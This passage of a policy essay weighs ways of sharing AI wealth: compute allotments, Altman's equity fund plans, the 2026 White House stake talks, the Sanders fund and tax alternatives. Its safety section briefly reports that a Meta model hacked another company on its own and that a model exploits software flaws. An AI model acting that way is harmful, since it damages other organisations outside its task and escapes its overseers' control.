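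Pools would still be small compared with the largest buyers. Under Altman's split, everyone in Japan would have to pool their tokens to match a company that bought 1% of the tokens allotted to the market.

A pool of token holders also lacks a union's main source of leverage, the strike. A nurses' strike keeps a hospital from running normally, but if people refuse to use their tokens, the provider can sell the spare capacity to somebody else. Holders would gain leverage only if they could take their allotments, and the public money behind them, to a competitor. They could not easily build a competitor themselves, because OpenAI forbids using its models' output to develop rival models, and Anthropic forbids using its services to build competing ones. A tenants' group could therefore use its tokens more freely in a dispute with a landlord than in one with the company supplying the tokens.

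Zuckerberg expects equal access to help people a great deal against richer opponents. He argues that a world where everybody has a superintelligent lawyer is fairer than one where only one person does, and this seems right for small cases. In a dispute over a $900 deposit, more compute would turn up nothing new after an hour of work, so a tenant would be on equal terms with a landlord who owns a thousand flats. A patent case can absorb far more work, so the side that could buy extra compute would keep its advantage.

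### The safety objection

Some abilities that would make an allotment valuable would also make it dangerous. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, which is why it gave the model to so few organisations. If one person in a million wanted to use such a model to do serious harm, a worldwide allotment would give 8,000 such people access to it.

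Zuckerberg replies that restricting AI concentrates power, and that society can protect itself by making sure defenders are stronger. Police, armed forces and security teams would have more compute than criminals and sometimes better models. He points to open-source software, which he says has become more secure because many people can find and fix its flaws. For biological and chemical weapons, he would control physical materials and develop cures faster. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done much damage. He would change course if harmful examples began to appear.

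His argument is stronger for software than for biology. A company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, though a hospital with old equipment may install it too late. Nobody can update human bodies that way, and waiting for the first harmful example is a poor rule when that example might be an epidemic. His reply is also incompatible with equal access, because it requires the defenders to have more compute.

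*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. Rules about which customers get access to a model would do little about harm the model causes by itself.

Anthropic compromised by giving everyone the guarded version of its model and giving vetted organisations the less guarded one. A universal allotment could copy this by giving everyone the same amount of compute but letting vetted holders do more with it. That would still require the filters and records that leave holders with so little control. Zuckerberg wants to offer a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what people do with their agents. That would suit the union planning its strike, but it would also rule out the kind of monitoring that Anthropic and OpenAI use to catch misuse.

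### Guarantees that would give holders more control

The easiest guarantee to add is due process. A provider would have to give notice and reasons before cutting someone off, and an independent body would hear appeals. In an emergency, the provider could act first, with a hearing a few days later. Anthropic asked the government for something similar in June, when it called for a process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Due process would make an allotment more secure, but the provider would still set the terms of its use.

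People would have some bargaining power if they could choose their provider. The allotment could work like a voucher that every company had to accept, so a holder who disliked one company's refusals or records could switch to another. Goodman suggests borrowing from the law of railways and telephone networks, which had to serve all customers on equal terms. In June 2026, a person with a voucher could have moved from Fable 5 to another company's model on the day of the order. But late that month GPT-5.6 was closed to the public as well, so being able to switch would not have protected someone who needed the newest models.

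Legal title would make the allotment the holder's property, which OpenAI's credits expressly are not. Holders could claim its full value if a provider cancelled it. They could also sell it, lend it, leave it to their children or put it into a pool, but they would still not decide which models the data centre ran.

Open models, which anyone can download, run and alter, would come closest to a control right. If the allotment were time on chips instead of tokens from one company's model, a holder could choose the model, change what it refuses and keep using it after its maker stopped offering it. Open models alone are not enough because, as researchers Goodman quotes point out, running them at scale takes the same scarce chips. They also carry the greatest safety risk of the four guarantees. A company can withdraw a dangerous model from its own servers, as Anthropic did within hours, but nobody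 can recall a model that many people have already copied.

A person with all four guarantees would control her own share of compute but have no vote on what the company did with the rest, including how much went to self-improvement. Goodman would at least make companies disclose how much compute they control, what they charge and who gets it, including how much they keep for themselves. Without those figures, nobody could check whether Zuckerberg's "significant majority" had reached the public. Goodman also proposes that builders of large data centres set aside "civic compute credits" for non-profits, schools and local governments, much as American cable companies had to reserve channels for public use. A town council could then decide openly how to use its credits, and residents who disagreed could vote the councillors out.

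## What have Altman, OpenAI and the White House proposed for a national equity fund?

A national equity fund would transfer some of the shares in AI companies to public ownership, whereas an allotment of compute would leave their ownership unchanged. Altman published a plan for such a fund in March 2021, twenty months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has since presented a much smaller version to the White House.

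### The American Equity Fund

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) argued that income taxes had not worked very well against inequality and would work much worse once machines did most of the work. He proposed taxing companies and land instead, because he expected them to hold most of the wealth.

Each year, companies above a certain valuation would give an American Equity Fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and private landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land in dollars. The fund would distribute the cash and shares annually to every citizen over 18, so individuals rather than the state would own the shares in the long term.

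A company could pay in new shares instead of cash. A company with 975 million shares would issue 25 million more and give them to the fund, leaving its previous owners with 97.5% of the business. Altman preferred this to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, postpone them or move them abroad. He also thought that citizens who owned shares would want companies to do well.

Altman offered the plan as a "conversation starter" and raised several of its problems himself. Companies might move abroad, so he suggested a test based on how much of their revenue came from America. They might also stay private, so a private company with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue would build up a tax debt in shares until it went public, or eventually settle in cash. He was more worried that companies would return money to shareholders instead of investing it. The tax would encourage this,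 because a company that pays out $10 billion is then worth about $10 billion less, which cuts its next tax bill by $250 million.

Altman also proposed a constitutional amendment to limit the tax rates, so that voters could not keep raising them to increase their own payments. People would not be allowed to sell or borrow against future distributions, although he proposed no such ban for shares already in their accounts. The full rates would apply only once GDP had grown by 50% from the day the law passed. The American economy had taken 13 years to grow that much by 2019, but Altman expected AI to speed up growth.

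### Where the $13,500 comes from

Altman estimated that the fund would pay each adult about $13,500 a year after a decade. He started with American companies worth $50 trillion and private land worth $30 trillion, excluding buildings, and assumed that both values would double in ten years. A 2.5% tax on the resulting $160 trillion would raise $4 trillion, or $16,000 for each of 250 million adults.

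The lower figure comes from another of his assumptions, that the tax itself would knock 15% off the value of companies and land.

| | Companies | Land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $80 trillion |
| Doubled after ten years | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $160 trillion |
| Less 15% | $85 trillion | $51 trillion | $136 trillion |
| Yearly tax at 2.5% | $2.125 trillion | $1.275 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
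| For each adult | $8,500 in shares | $5,100 in cash | $13,600 |

Altman evidently rounded $13,600 down. More than 60% of the payment would be in shares, so a person who needed all of it for rent would have to sell the shares.

His 15% looks too low. In the simplest textbook model, the price of an asset is

price = yearly income ÷ (required return − growth rate + tax rate)

If a plot of land brings in $5,000 a year and investors require a return five percentage points above the growth rate, they will pay $5,000 ÷ 0.05, or $100,000, without the tax. With the tax, they will pay $5,000 ÷ 0.075, or about $67,000, which is one third less. For the price to fall by only 15%, the land would have to bring in about 14% of its price each year, far more than most land or large companies pay their owners. If everything lost a third of its value, the yearly payment would be about $10,700.

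Altman's estimate of the tax base is also high, because the $50 trillion is the market value of all American companies and the tax would apply only to those above a certain size. But he left out any extra growth from AI, which he said could make the payment much higher. Most of the uncertainty in his figure comes from that growth. If company and land values tripled over the decade instead of doubling, the payment would be about $20,400 under his other assumptions.

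Some people would pay in more than they got out. A single adult who owned land worth $540,000 would roughly break even, because the land tax would be $13,500 a year, about what they would receive. A widow with a modest house and a small pension might lose money if she lived in an expensive city.

### How fast the public's share would grow

Each year's new shares would dilute everybody who already held some, including the public. At the end of the first year people would own 2.5% of each taxed company. In the second, that holding would shrink to about 2.44% as the company issued more shares, and the new ones would bring it up to 4.94%. If nobody sold, the public's share after *n* years would be

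1 − 0.975ⁿ

| Years of the tax | Share owned by the public, if nobody sells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 11.9% |
| 10 | 22.4% |
| 20 | 39.7% |
| 28 | 50.8% |

Existing investors could still make money. Someone with $1,000 in a company that doubled in value over the decade would have about $1,550 instead of $2,000, before counting any initial drop in the price. This is why Altman insisted that the tax rate stay well below companies' average growth rate.

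A public that owned 22% of every large American company would be the biggest shareholder in many of them. Altman did not discuss how it might use its votes. His essay promised people the "freedoms, powers, autonomies" that come with economic self-determination, but his examples were paying for education, health care or housing and starting a company, which are powers that come from having money to spend. He also conceded that the government would need to balance people's desire for higher share prices against the environment and human rights. A citizen who received $8,500 of new shares each year would have a reason to oppose a rule that reduced the companies' profits, even if she would otherwise have supported it.

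### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI returned to the idea on 6 April 2026 in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page set of proposals that includes a Public Wealth Fund. This fund has the same purpose as the American Equity Fund but differs from it in almost every other way.

Altman's essay specified a tax, but in the 2026 paper OpenAI says only that policymakers and AI companies should decide together how to seed the fund. The fund would then hold its assets as long-term investments in both AI companies and the broader economy, The Decoder reported. Citizens might receive the returns directly, whatever their starting wealth, but they would not hold the shares.

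Spreading the fund's investments across industries would make the payments safer. If an AI company failed, or a cheaper competitor took its customers, the fund would still own parts of banks, railways and supermarkets. But it would have less money to invest in AI laboratories, so it would have fewer votes at the companies whose decisions matter most here. It would also gain less if AI companies took most of the growth.

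Nobody has said who would cast any votes the fund had. In Nolan (2026), *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, Hamza Chaudhry, who leads work on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, noted that the proposals had not settled who would sit on the fund's board, whether it would vote its shares or hold them passively, or how a dividend would reach households. Tech Policy Press complained of the fund's "vague mechanisms".

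The paper does offer people a say in one place, where it proposes formal channels through which workers could influence how their employers use AI. A nurse, for example, might help decide whether her hospital lets a model plan shifts. She would have that right because she works there, not because she owns a stake.

### The stake talks of 2026

Altman had been describing some form of government ownership to officials in private. Nolan dates the first approaches to early 2025, while The Next Web (2026) says they began at the start of 2026. In early June, Altman spent nearly an hour with Senator Bernie Sanders, whose bill would transfer half of each large AI company to the public. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told Sanders he could not support 50% but wanted to work together on the general idea.

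President Trump made the talks public on 5 June. He told reporters aboard Air Force One that companies might give "pieces" to the American public, which would become "a partner" in the AI revolution. The remarks surprised technology executives, according to Axios. Five days later he said that the public would become "very rich" and that the plan would be very popular. He had promised to meet the executives about it, but they had reportedly not yet received invitations (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’*). Trump called the public a partner, but he offered it money rather than the role in running the business that partners normally have.

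Industry sources told Nolan that the stake might be between 1% and 5%. Companies would donate the shares, so the government would not have to ask Congress for money. The government would probably still need Congress's permission to hold shares in private companies, unless it found or created an affiliated body that could hold them.

Vice President JD Vance gave a fuller economic defence of the idea in a podcast interview. He said AI companies might create several trillion dollars of value over 10 to 20 years and that taxes alone would struggle to spread it widely enough, according to Digital Today, a South Korean news site. Economists call the alternative pre-distribution, in which more people own the asset from the start. The income then reaches them without a new vote on taxes each year, whereas redistribution taxes some of the owners' income after they collect it. The donated shares would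 need to reach the public early, because they grow in value for the public only after the transfer.

At the start of July, the Financial Times reported that Altman wanted each of the leading American AI companies to give 5% of its equity. Tom's Hardware calculated that OpenAI's 5% would be worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. Altman had raised the idea with Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

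The new proposal is small compared with Altman's 2021 plan. The tax in that plan would have given the public 4.9% of OpenAI after two years and then continued, while the new proposal is a single donation. At full size, the 2021 plan's American Equity Fund would also have collected about $2.1 trillion in shares each year, about fifty times the value of the OpenAI stake.

A person familiar with the talks called them "very preliminary" in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). One possibility was to put the shares into Trump accounts, the investment accounts that the federal government now seeds for children at birth. The government's 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel was an encouraging example, since Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% in under a year, during a broad rally in chip stocks. But the government acquired that stake under an existing law, the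 CHIPS Act, and a deal with the AI companies would probably need a new law.

In July 2026 the plan specified a percentage and the president liked it, but no second company was willing to give shares and there was no agreed body to hold them. At the end of the month, Fortune (2026) was still asking who would choose the fund's investments, where the money would come from, how the government would earn income and what would happen if AI shares fell.

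The answers depend on how the fund gets its shares. If companies donate them, a crash would shrink people's payments but cost taxpayers nothing. If the government buys them, taxpayers could lose what they paid. Either way, the fund might wait years for income, because companies that lose money rarely pay dividends. It could raise cash sooner by selling shares, but that would reduce the public's stake in the companies that were supposed to build its wealth.

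### Anthropic and the other companies

Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would join. Nolan, citing the Financial Times, reported that Trump's announcement had caught Anthropic off guard and that a person close to the company said it was not discussing a stake with the administration.

Anthropic was absent from the talks but has written about public ownership. Its *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) included national funds with stakes in AI among nine groups of ideas for further study, without endorsing them. It described them as suited to a future with dramatic job losses. It also noted that government investment could "shape the sector's behavior" as well as share the wealth. This claim about control goes further than anything Altman wrote about the American Equity Fund.

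Anthropic took a firmer but narrower position in June 2026. Its Economic Policy Framework (Anthropic, 2026) sorts policies by how bad unemployment becomes. It includes wealth funds only in the worst case, when unemployment passes its historical peaks, as one of several ways to redistribute income that the company is "not yet ready to advocate".

Anthropic does support a capital account for every American, even at today's unemployment rate of around 5%. Its plan would extend the accounts the government opens at birth, first to young adults entering work and workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, then to all working-age adults. Holders could draw on the money to retrain, gain a qualification or move house. The accounts can currently hold only index funds, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains, and the company wants to let them receive shares in AI companies too.

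The case for starting early is that savings need time to grow. At the rate Altman assumed for companies, money would double in ten years, so a bookkeeper who lost her job two years after receiving $1,000 would have only about $1,150. Anthropic admits that the accounts would do little for people who lose work soon, and would pair the accounts with unemployment insurance and other income support.

Individual accounts would avoid the conflict of interest in a government stake. Account holders would own the shares, so the officials who regulate Anthropic would not also manage a holding in it. But the framework does not specify who would vote those shares, and someone with $200 of Anthropic stock has little reason to research how to vote.

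Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also suggested a more conventional remedy. He wrote in June that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, governments could fund a universal basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). Anthropic also committed $350 million to economic research and a fellowship programme alongside its framework. That is less than 1% of the value of a 5% stake in OpenAI, but OpenAI has only suggested contributing those shares.

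### Would the shares buy protection from regulation?

Many people suspect that OpenAI wants something in return. Prospect, a British magazine, suggests that the fund may be best understood as a way to "fend off regulation, maybe even as a bribe". Investors told Axios that it looked like a publicity stunt, and one investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to win favour with the administration. Fortune (2026) had reported in April that critics saw OpenAI's policy ideas as cover for "regulatory nihilism".

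News of the 5% offer came within a week of the restricted preview of GPT-5.6, while the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. As Axios pointed out, a government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial interest in that decision. OpenAI had also just filed confidentially for a stock market listing. Nolan observes that giving away a small stake before the listing would cost relatively little and earn a lot of goodwill.

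OpenAI gives a different reason. It warns in its April paper that the gains from AI may concentrate in a few "firms like OpenAI". According to The Next Web, Altman has argued in the talks that a public stake is the best way to share those gains. Anthropic likewise says that AI companies that earn transformative returns are obliged to ensure those returns are broadly shared.

Altman's record suggests that he didn't make the offer because the government delayed GPT-5.6. He had been making it for months before the delay, and he had published the principle five years earlier, when he had no model awaiting approval. It is harder to defend how much the offer has shrunk. At OpenAI's March valuation, the tax he once recommended would cost the company about $21 billion in shares every year, and its competitors would have to pay it too. He now proposes one voluntary payment. He might sincerely want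 reform and have settled for this because Congress would never pass the tax, or he might want the credit at a lower price, and he may well have both motives.

The stake's effect on the government's incentives matters more than his motive. Suppose a new safety rule would cut OpenAI's value by 10%. A public holding of 5% would lose about $4.3 billion, or $17 for each of 250 million adults. No sensible government would give up a useful rule to avoid that loss. But a president who had told voters they were going to be very rich might still hesitate, because the loss would show up in their accounts. The conflict of interest would grow with the stake. A fund large enough to replace people's wages would give the government and voters a strong reason to keep AI profits high.

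Equal gifts from every leading company would remove one danger, that the government would favour OpenAI over Google or Anthropic. They would not stop it from favouring all of them over smaller rivals. David Sherman, a strategist at the computing network io.net, told Axios that a stake would give a company "a government stamp of approval" while other developers struggled to afford chips. (His company sells an alternative source of computing power, so he has an interest too.)

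Other opponents fear instead that stakes would give the government influence over the companies. In *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, an article on the website of the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) ask Congress to reject federal stakes and to stop agencies from using regulation, contracts, export controls or informal pressure to favor particular companies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also warned against government stakes, although he acknowledged that Sanders's proposal appeals even to conservatives (Ma 2026). The events of June lend some weight to their fear, since the administration restricted two companies' models without owning shares in either. If the government also owned shares, officials could press a company as both its regulator and its investor.

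Altman's answer is to keep ownership and rule-making separate. He wrote in the Financial Times that week that the laboratories develop the technology, but "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules". On this view, the public doesn't need votes at OpenAI because it already votes in elections. That works only if representatives would make the same rules whether or not the public owned shares.

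## How much would each person receive, and is a share better than a tax?

At current values, a 5% stake in OpenAI would pay each American about $9 a year, and half of every large AI company would pay about $1,000. Both figures come from the same calculation:

yearly payment = value of the companies × public stake × payout rate ÷ number of residents

The payout rate is the part of its own value that a fund hands out each year. Senator Sanders's summary of his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, sets it at 5%. The summary estimates that the fund would hold $7 trillion, so it would pay out $350 billion a year, or $1,000 for each of 350 million people. (The real population is slightly smaller, which is why the summary promises "more than $1,000".)

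### Yearly payments at current values

OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) put the company's value at $730 billion in February, before new investment. By November it was $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market, 19 November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It was worth about $2.03 trillion at the 2 December share price given in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026).

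In the table, "all leading AI companies" means the companies that the Sanders bill would cover. If a half stake in them is worth $7 trillion, together they are worth $14 trillion. That estimate predates the autumn fall in technology shares, but it is still plausible because OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns the AI company xAI) are together worth roughly $12 trillion, without counting Google, Amazon or Meta. However, the bill would take shares only in the AI parts of mixed companies.

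| Public stake | Value of the companies | Value of the stake | Yearly payout at 5% | Per resident | If values halve | If values rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $9 | $4 | $89 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $3.28 trillion | $164 billion | $8.2 billion | $23 | $12 | $234 |
| 5% of all leading AI companies | $14 trillion | $700 billion | $35 billion | $100 | $50 | $1,000 |
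| 50% of all leading AI companies (Sanders) | $14 trillion | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,000 | $500 | $10,000 |

Alaska's fund paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. A payment of that size would help a family of four, which would get $4,000, but nobody could live on it. Only the last figure in the table comes near the $12,000 a year paid in the OpenResearch trial or the $13,500 that Altman once forecast for each adult. To pay that much, the companies would have to be worth $140 trillion, more than the world economy now produces in a year.

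The $1,000 is a maximum at these values. The bill would send the payout to the Treasury for direct payments "and other measures", such as health care and housing, and any money spent on those measures would reduce the amount left for cash payments.

The 5% stake may never exist. The policy blogger Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, cites a Washington Sun report that Altman privately denied any such plan. Trump said only "I might" when asked in October about taking a national share.

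### What the payment depends on

The column for halved values is realistic. Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November, according to a chart in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost nearly $500 billion in its first four trading days and that its shares fell below their $83 offering price. Eight days later they were near $113. A fund that set its payment by the price on 24 November would have paid over a quarter less on its Anthropic shares than one that waited until 2 December. Paying 5% of the average value over five years would reduce the effect of such swings, so if values halved, the Sanders payment would drop to $900 in the first year instead of $500.

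A steadier formula would still need a source of cash. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in the autumn, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Before expenses, all of that revenue would come to $143 per American. A 5% payout on half of OpenAI would be $31 billion, more than 60% of that revenue, and OpenAI has already committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres. Most of the $1,000 would therefore have to come from investors who expect profits later.

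To get money from those investors, the fund would have to sell them shares. Cameron points out that a 5% payout is about ten times the dividend yield that technology shares usually provide. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell 5% of its shares each year, and a 50% stake would shrink to 24% after 14 years. The payments could still grow if share prices rose by more than about 5.3% a year.

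Cameron concludes that the government can use its shares for influence or for income, but can't keep doing both. That is right for companies that reinvest everything, but a mature company could pay dividends or buy back shares from all its owners in proportion to their holdings, and the fund would then collect cash without losing its fraction. He also doubts that the fund would be worth $7 trillion once the government had seized half of each company to slow it down. The more strictly the public used its control, the lower the payment would probably be.

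The profits might also go to companies in which the public had no stake. Suppose an insurer replaces $10 million of claims handling with AI that costs $2 million. The AI laboratory spends $1.5 million of that on chips, electricity and land for computing, and has $500,000 left. The insurer saves $8 million and keeps it as profit until competitors force it to cut its premiums. A 5% stake in the laboratory would then be a claim on $25,000, compared with $400,000 for a 5% stake in the insurer. Owners of land with cheap power might gain as well, although *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* cites a figure from Trammell and Patel that natural resources have so far received less than 5% of income.

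The Sanders bill covers data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as AI services, so it would apply to many of the laboratories' suppliers, but not to the insurer. Altman's 5% plan would not apply to the insurer or to most of the suppliers.

### Would the public share the losses?

Cameron objects that a large fund would tie public finances to a handful of risky companies. But according to Sanders's summary, the companies would bear any losses if they fell in value, and the federal government would not. This is true for taxpayers because the fund would pay nothing for its stake, as with donated shares. Shareholders also don't owe a failed company's debts, so at worst the shares would become worthless.

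The public would still lose income it had come to expect. If Congress used the payout for health care and share prices halved, it would have to find $175 billion a year elsewhere or cut spending on care. A crash in AI shares would also reduce ordinary tax revenue, making the shortfall harder to cover.

The risk of a bailout is the harder part of the objection. The bill prohibits using the fund's money to rescue AI companies, but a later Congress could vote to use other money, and would face more pressure to do so with 350 million people waiting for a payment. However, governments also rescue companies they don't own. In 2008 the American government bailed out banks and an insurance company, though it had held no shares in them, because it feared what their collapse would do to everyone else. It might also rescue an AI company that ran hospitals' records and banks' payments, whoever owned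 it. If so, taxpayers already carry some of the risk and get none of the profit, which is an argument for taking the shares.

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) treats public stakes as a form of insurance, because nobody knows how far AI will advance. If AI disappoints, the payment will be small but most people will still have jobs. If AI replaces them, the companies should be worth far more. The insurance would fail if AI took people's jobs while competition kept AI companies' profits low, because the gains would then go to firms like the insurer in the example. A fund that owned part of the whole economy would be much less exposed to that risk.

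### A model of shares and cash

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, published in September 2026, compares universal basic capital with universal basic income using a simple model of the economy. In the model, production needs physical capital, such as buildings, chips and robots, and instructions for using it, which either people or AI can supply. Neither input is much use without the other. A warehouse robot does nothing without a program, and a second copy of the program moves no more boxes without a second robot.

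Income then goes to whichever necessary input is scarce. As long as people have to supply some of the instructions, they keep part of the income. Once AI can do every essential task, the share that goes to human work falls towards zero, as in Restrepo's model. The share that goes to AI software eventually does too, because software can be copied onto every available machine, so instructions become plentiful and the number of machines limits production. The software's share may rise sharply at first, but in the long run the owners of physical capital receive nearly all the income.

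At that point only differences in capital income still matter. If people within the country own all the capital,

spread of incomes = (1 − tax rate on capital)² × spread of capital income

The spread is measured by the variance, a standard measure of how far incomes lie from the average. Universal basic capital reduces the last term, because everyone owns some of the capital. A universal basic income doesn't change the spread by itself, because it adds the same amount to every income. If two people have $10,000 and $110,000 and each receives another $10,000, they are still $100,000 apart, although the richer one now has six times as much as the other instead of eleven. The tax on capital that pays for the basic income is what reduces the spread.

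In a village of ten people, one owns all the machines and earns $1 million a year from them, while the other nine earn nothing.

| | Owner's income | Income of each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| A 20% tax on capital income, shared equally | $820,000 | $20,000 |
| A 20% public stake, with equal dividends | $820,000 | $20,000 |

The two policies produce the same incomes in the first year, and each cuts the spread of incomes by 36%. Incomes under the two policies may diverge as the number of machines grows, because the dividend rises with capital income, while a cash benefit keeps up only if lawmakers tie it to that income. The paper that presents the model predicts that capital owners would lobby against such a link, and would have more reason to hide income or move it abroad under a cash benefit than under universal basic capital, but it calls this prediction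 speculative.

Universal basic capital may also distort investment less, because a fund that already owns its shares can pay out their returns without a new tax on capital. The model doesn't test this, because it leaves out how people decide what to save and how the fund acquires its shares. The distortion would arise from that acquisition. A surprise levy on existing companies would not undo investments that people had already made. But the Sanders bill would also take half of each new company once its yearly AI sales reached $200 million, and investors would expect this. Those who insisted on doubling their money would back only start-ups that they expected to quadruple in value.

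The prediction about software matters most for the stakes now under discussion. If it is right, a fund should own chips, data centres and robots, and a 5% stake in AI laboratories would be the wrong investment except where they own the hardware. The prediction depends on each input earning roughly what it contributes. A laboratory with the only model good enough to design new drugs could charge far more than that while its lead lasted. The economic model also assumes that more instructions can't make up for fewer machines, or more machines for fewer instructions, that people don't sell their public shares, and that AI stays under human control. The long-run result seems plausible to me only as a general direction, and a fund that held both laboratories and their suppliers would not have to rely on it.

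### Taxes on profits, compute and tokens

Taxes on "relevant companies" or capital gains would fund Amodei's basic income, leaving ownership as it is. In the same June essay, published with Anthropic's policy framework, he also named universal capital accounts as an option. He expects very fast growth to provide the tax base, and thinks the challenge will then be sharing the gains rather than encouraging growth.

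He gave no tax rates, but paying every American $12,000 a year would cost $4.2 trillion, most of what the federal government now collects in taxes. The revenue would depend heavily on which companies counted as "relevant", since a tax on AI laboratories alone would miss insurers and chip makers. A capital gains tax reaches further, but Americans pay it only when they sell, so a founder whose shares gained $10 billion could keep them for life and never owe it.

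Korinek and Lockwood judge taxes by whether they fall on the normal return or on rent. The normal return is the least that would persuade someone to invest, given the risk, and rent is anything above it. If investors need $8 million a year from a data centre and it earns $20 million, the rent is $12 million. A tax that took half the rent would leave them $14 million, so they would still build. A tax on compute is due whether or not there is any rent. If a second data centre also had to return $8 million but would earn $9 million and owe $2 million in compute tax, investors would be left with $7 million and would not build it.

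Rent is hard to identify, because a huge profit may be the reward for a risky bet. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into each of ten AI start-ups. Nine fail and the tenth returns $150 million. A 50% tax on the profit from that one success would take $70 million, leaving the investor with $80 million after investing $100 million. If the government also refunded half of the $90 million in losses, the investor would have $125 million and would still have had reason to invest. Korinek and Lockwood therefore want gains and losses treated alike, but admit that this is difficult in practice.

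They would tax tokens only for personal use, as part of a general shift from taxing wages to taxing consumption. Someone planning a holiday with a chatbot would pay, but a hospital scheduling operations would not. The tax would have to be a percentage of the price, because a fixed tax of $1 per million tokens would add 10% to the frontier price used earlier but make the cheap model almost 18 times as expensive.

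Korinek and Lockwood would save compute taxes for a later stage, when AI systems use much of the economy's output for their own purposes and taxes on human consumption no longer reach that output. They compare the problem to harvesting, where taking too much now leaves less to grow. In their simplest case, the best yearly tax on AI capital is about 4% of its value. The Sanders fund would take 5% of a half-share, or 2.5% of the whole.

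*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* favours compute taxes more, and token taxes less, than Korinek and Lockwood do. It finds that a token tax could reduce inequality more than a capital tax at first, but would become irrelevant as software's share of income shrank. The two papers disagree about compute mainly because this one measures how equally income is divided, while Korinek and Lockwood also count the data centres that a tax would prevent. If machines limit production, having fewer data centres would lower output, so a tax on rents should come first.

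The September paper describes a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which countries would cap the production of compute and robots, auction permits to build them, and pay the revenue to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend". The permits would work much like a compute tax that companies paid in advance, which makes it harder to evade. Some people would want fewer data centres, and the cap would let governments decide how much compute exists, which neither a dividend nor a profit tax would do by itself.

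### When a share and a profit tax pay the same

Like a profit tax, a non-voting share is a claim on a company's profits without a say in its decisions. The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits. If a company paid out all its after-tax profits, a 5% non-voting stake would bring in as much as raising its tax rate to about 25%, and a 50% stake would bring in as much as raising it to 60.5%.

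For a new investment, the result depends on who pays the costs. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a project that will return either $300 million or $40 million, and the public has a 5% claim.

| Public claim | Public's net gain if the project returns $300 million | If it returns $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares bought for $5 million | $10 million | −$3 million |
| Profit tax that refunds losses | $10 million | −$3 million |
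| Profit tax without refunds | $10 million | $0 |
| Donated non-voting shares | $15 million | $2 million |

Buying a share and levying a tax that refunds losses give the public the same result, because in both cases it pays 5% of the cost and receives 5% of the return. Donated shares give the public more because the other owners bear the whole cost, which is also why few companies are likely to donate many.

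Even when a tax and a share raise the same total, the money arrives at different times. A profit tax is due in the year a company makes a profit, while a shareholder has to wait for a dividend or sell. But a share has a market price before there are any profits, so a fund that held OpenAI stock could sell it today, when a profit tax might collect little.

A tax also keeps its percentage when a company raises money by selling new shares, while a stake is diluted. Deutscher reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March. A 5% stake acquired just before then would have shrunk to about 4.3%, although the company would have had $122 billion more to spend. A tax also covers future companies automatically. If a start-up overtook OpenAI in 2030, a fund built on donations from today's leading companies would own none of the start-up.

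Shares are harder to take back from the public than a tax. Congress can cut a tax rate in any budget, and owners who pay the tax will keep asking it to. To end a public stake, the government would have to sell it or give it away, which voters would notice, although it could divert the dividends more quietly. A well-designed tax on rents across the whole economy would probably raise more money than any stake that companies would volunteer. But neither that tax nor a non-voting share would let the public stop a company from releasing a model the public considered dangerous.

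## When does owning shares give a say in a company?

A voting share would give the public a say over the few matters that shareholders decide, and only if the public had enough votes to affect the result. Shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board chooses the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. In the United States, shareholders also vote on most mergers, on the sale of most of the company's assets and on changes to its charter, which sets out the rights of each kind of share.

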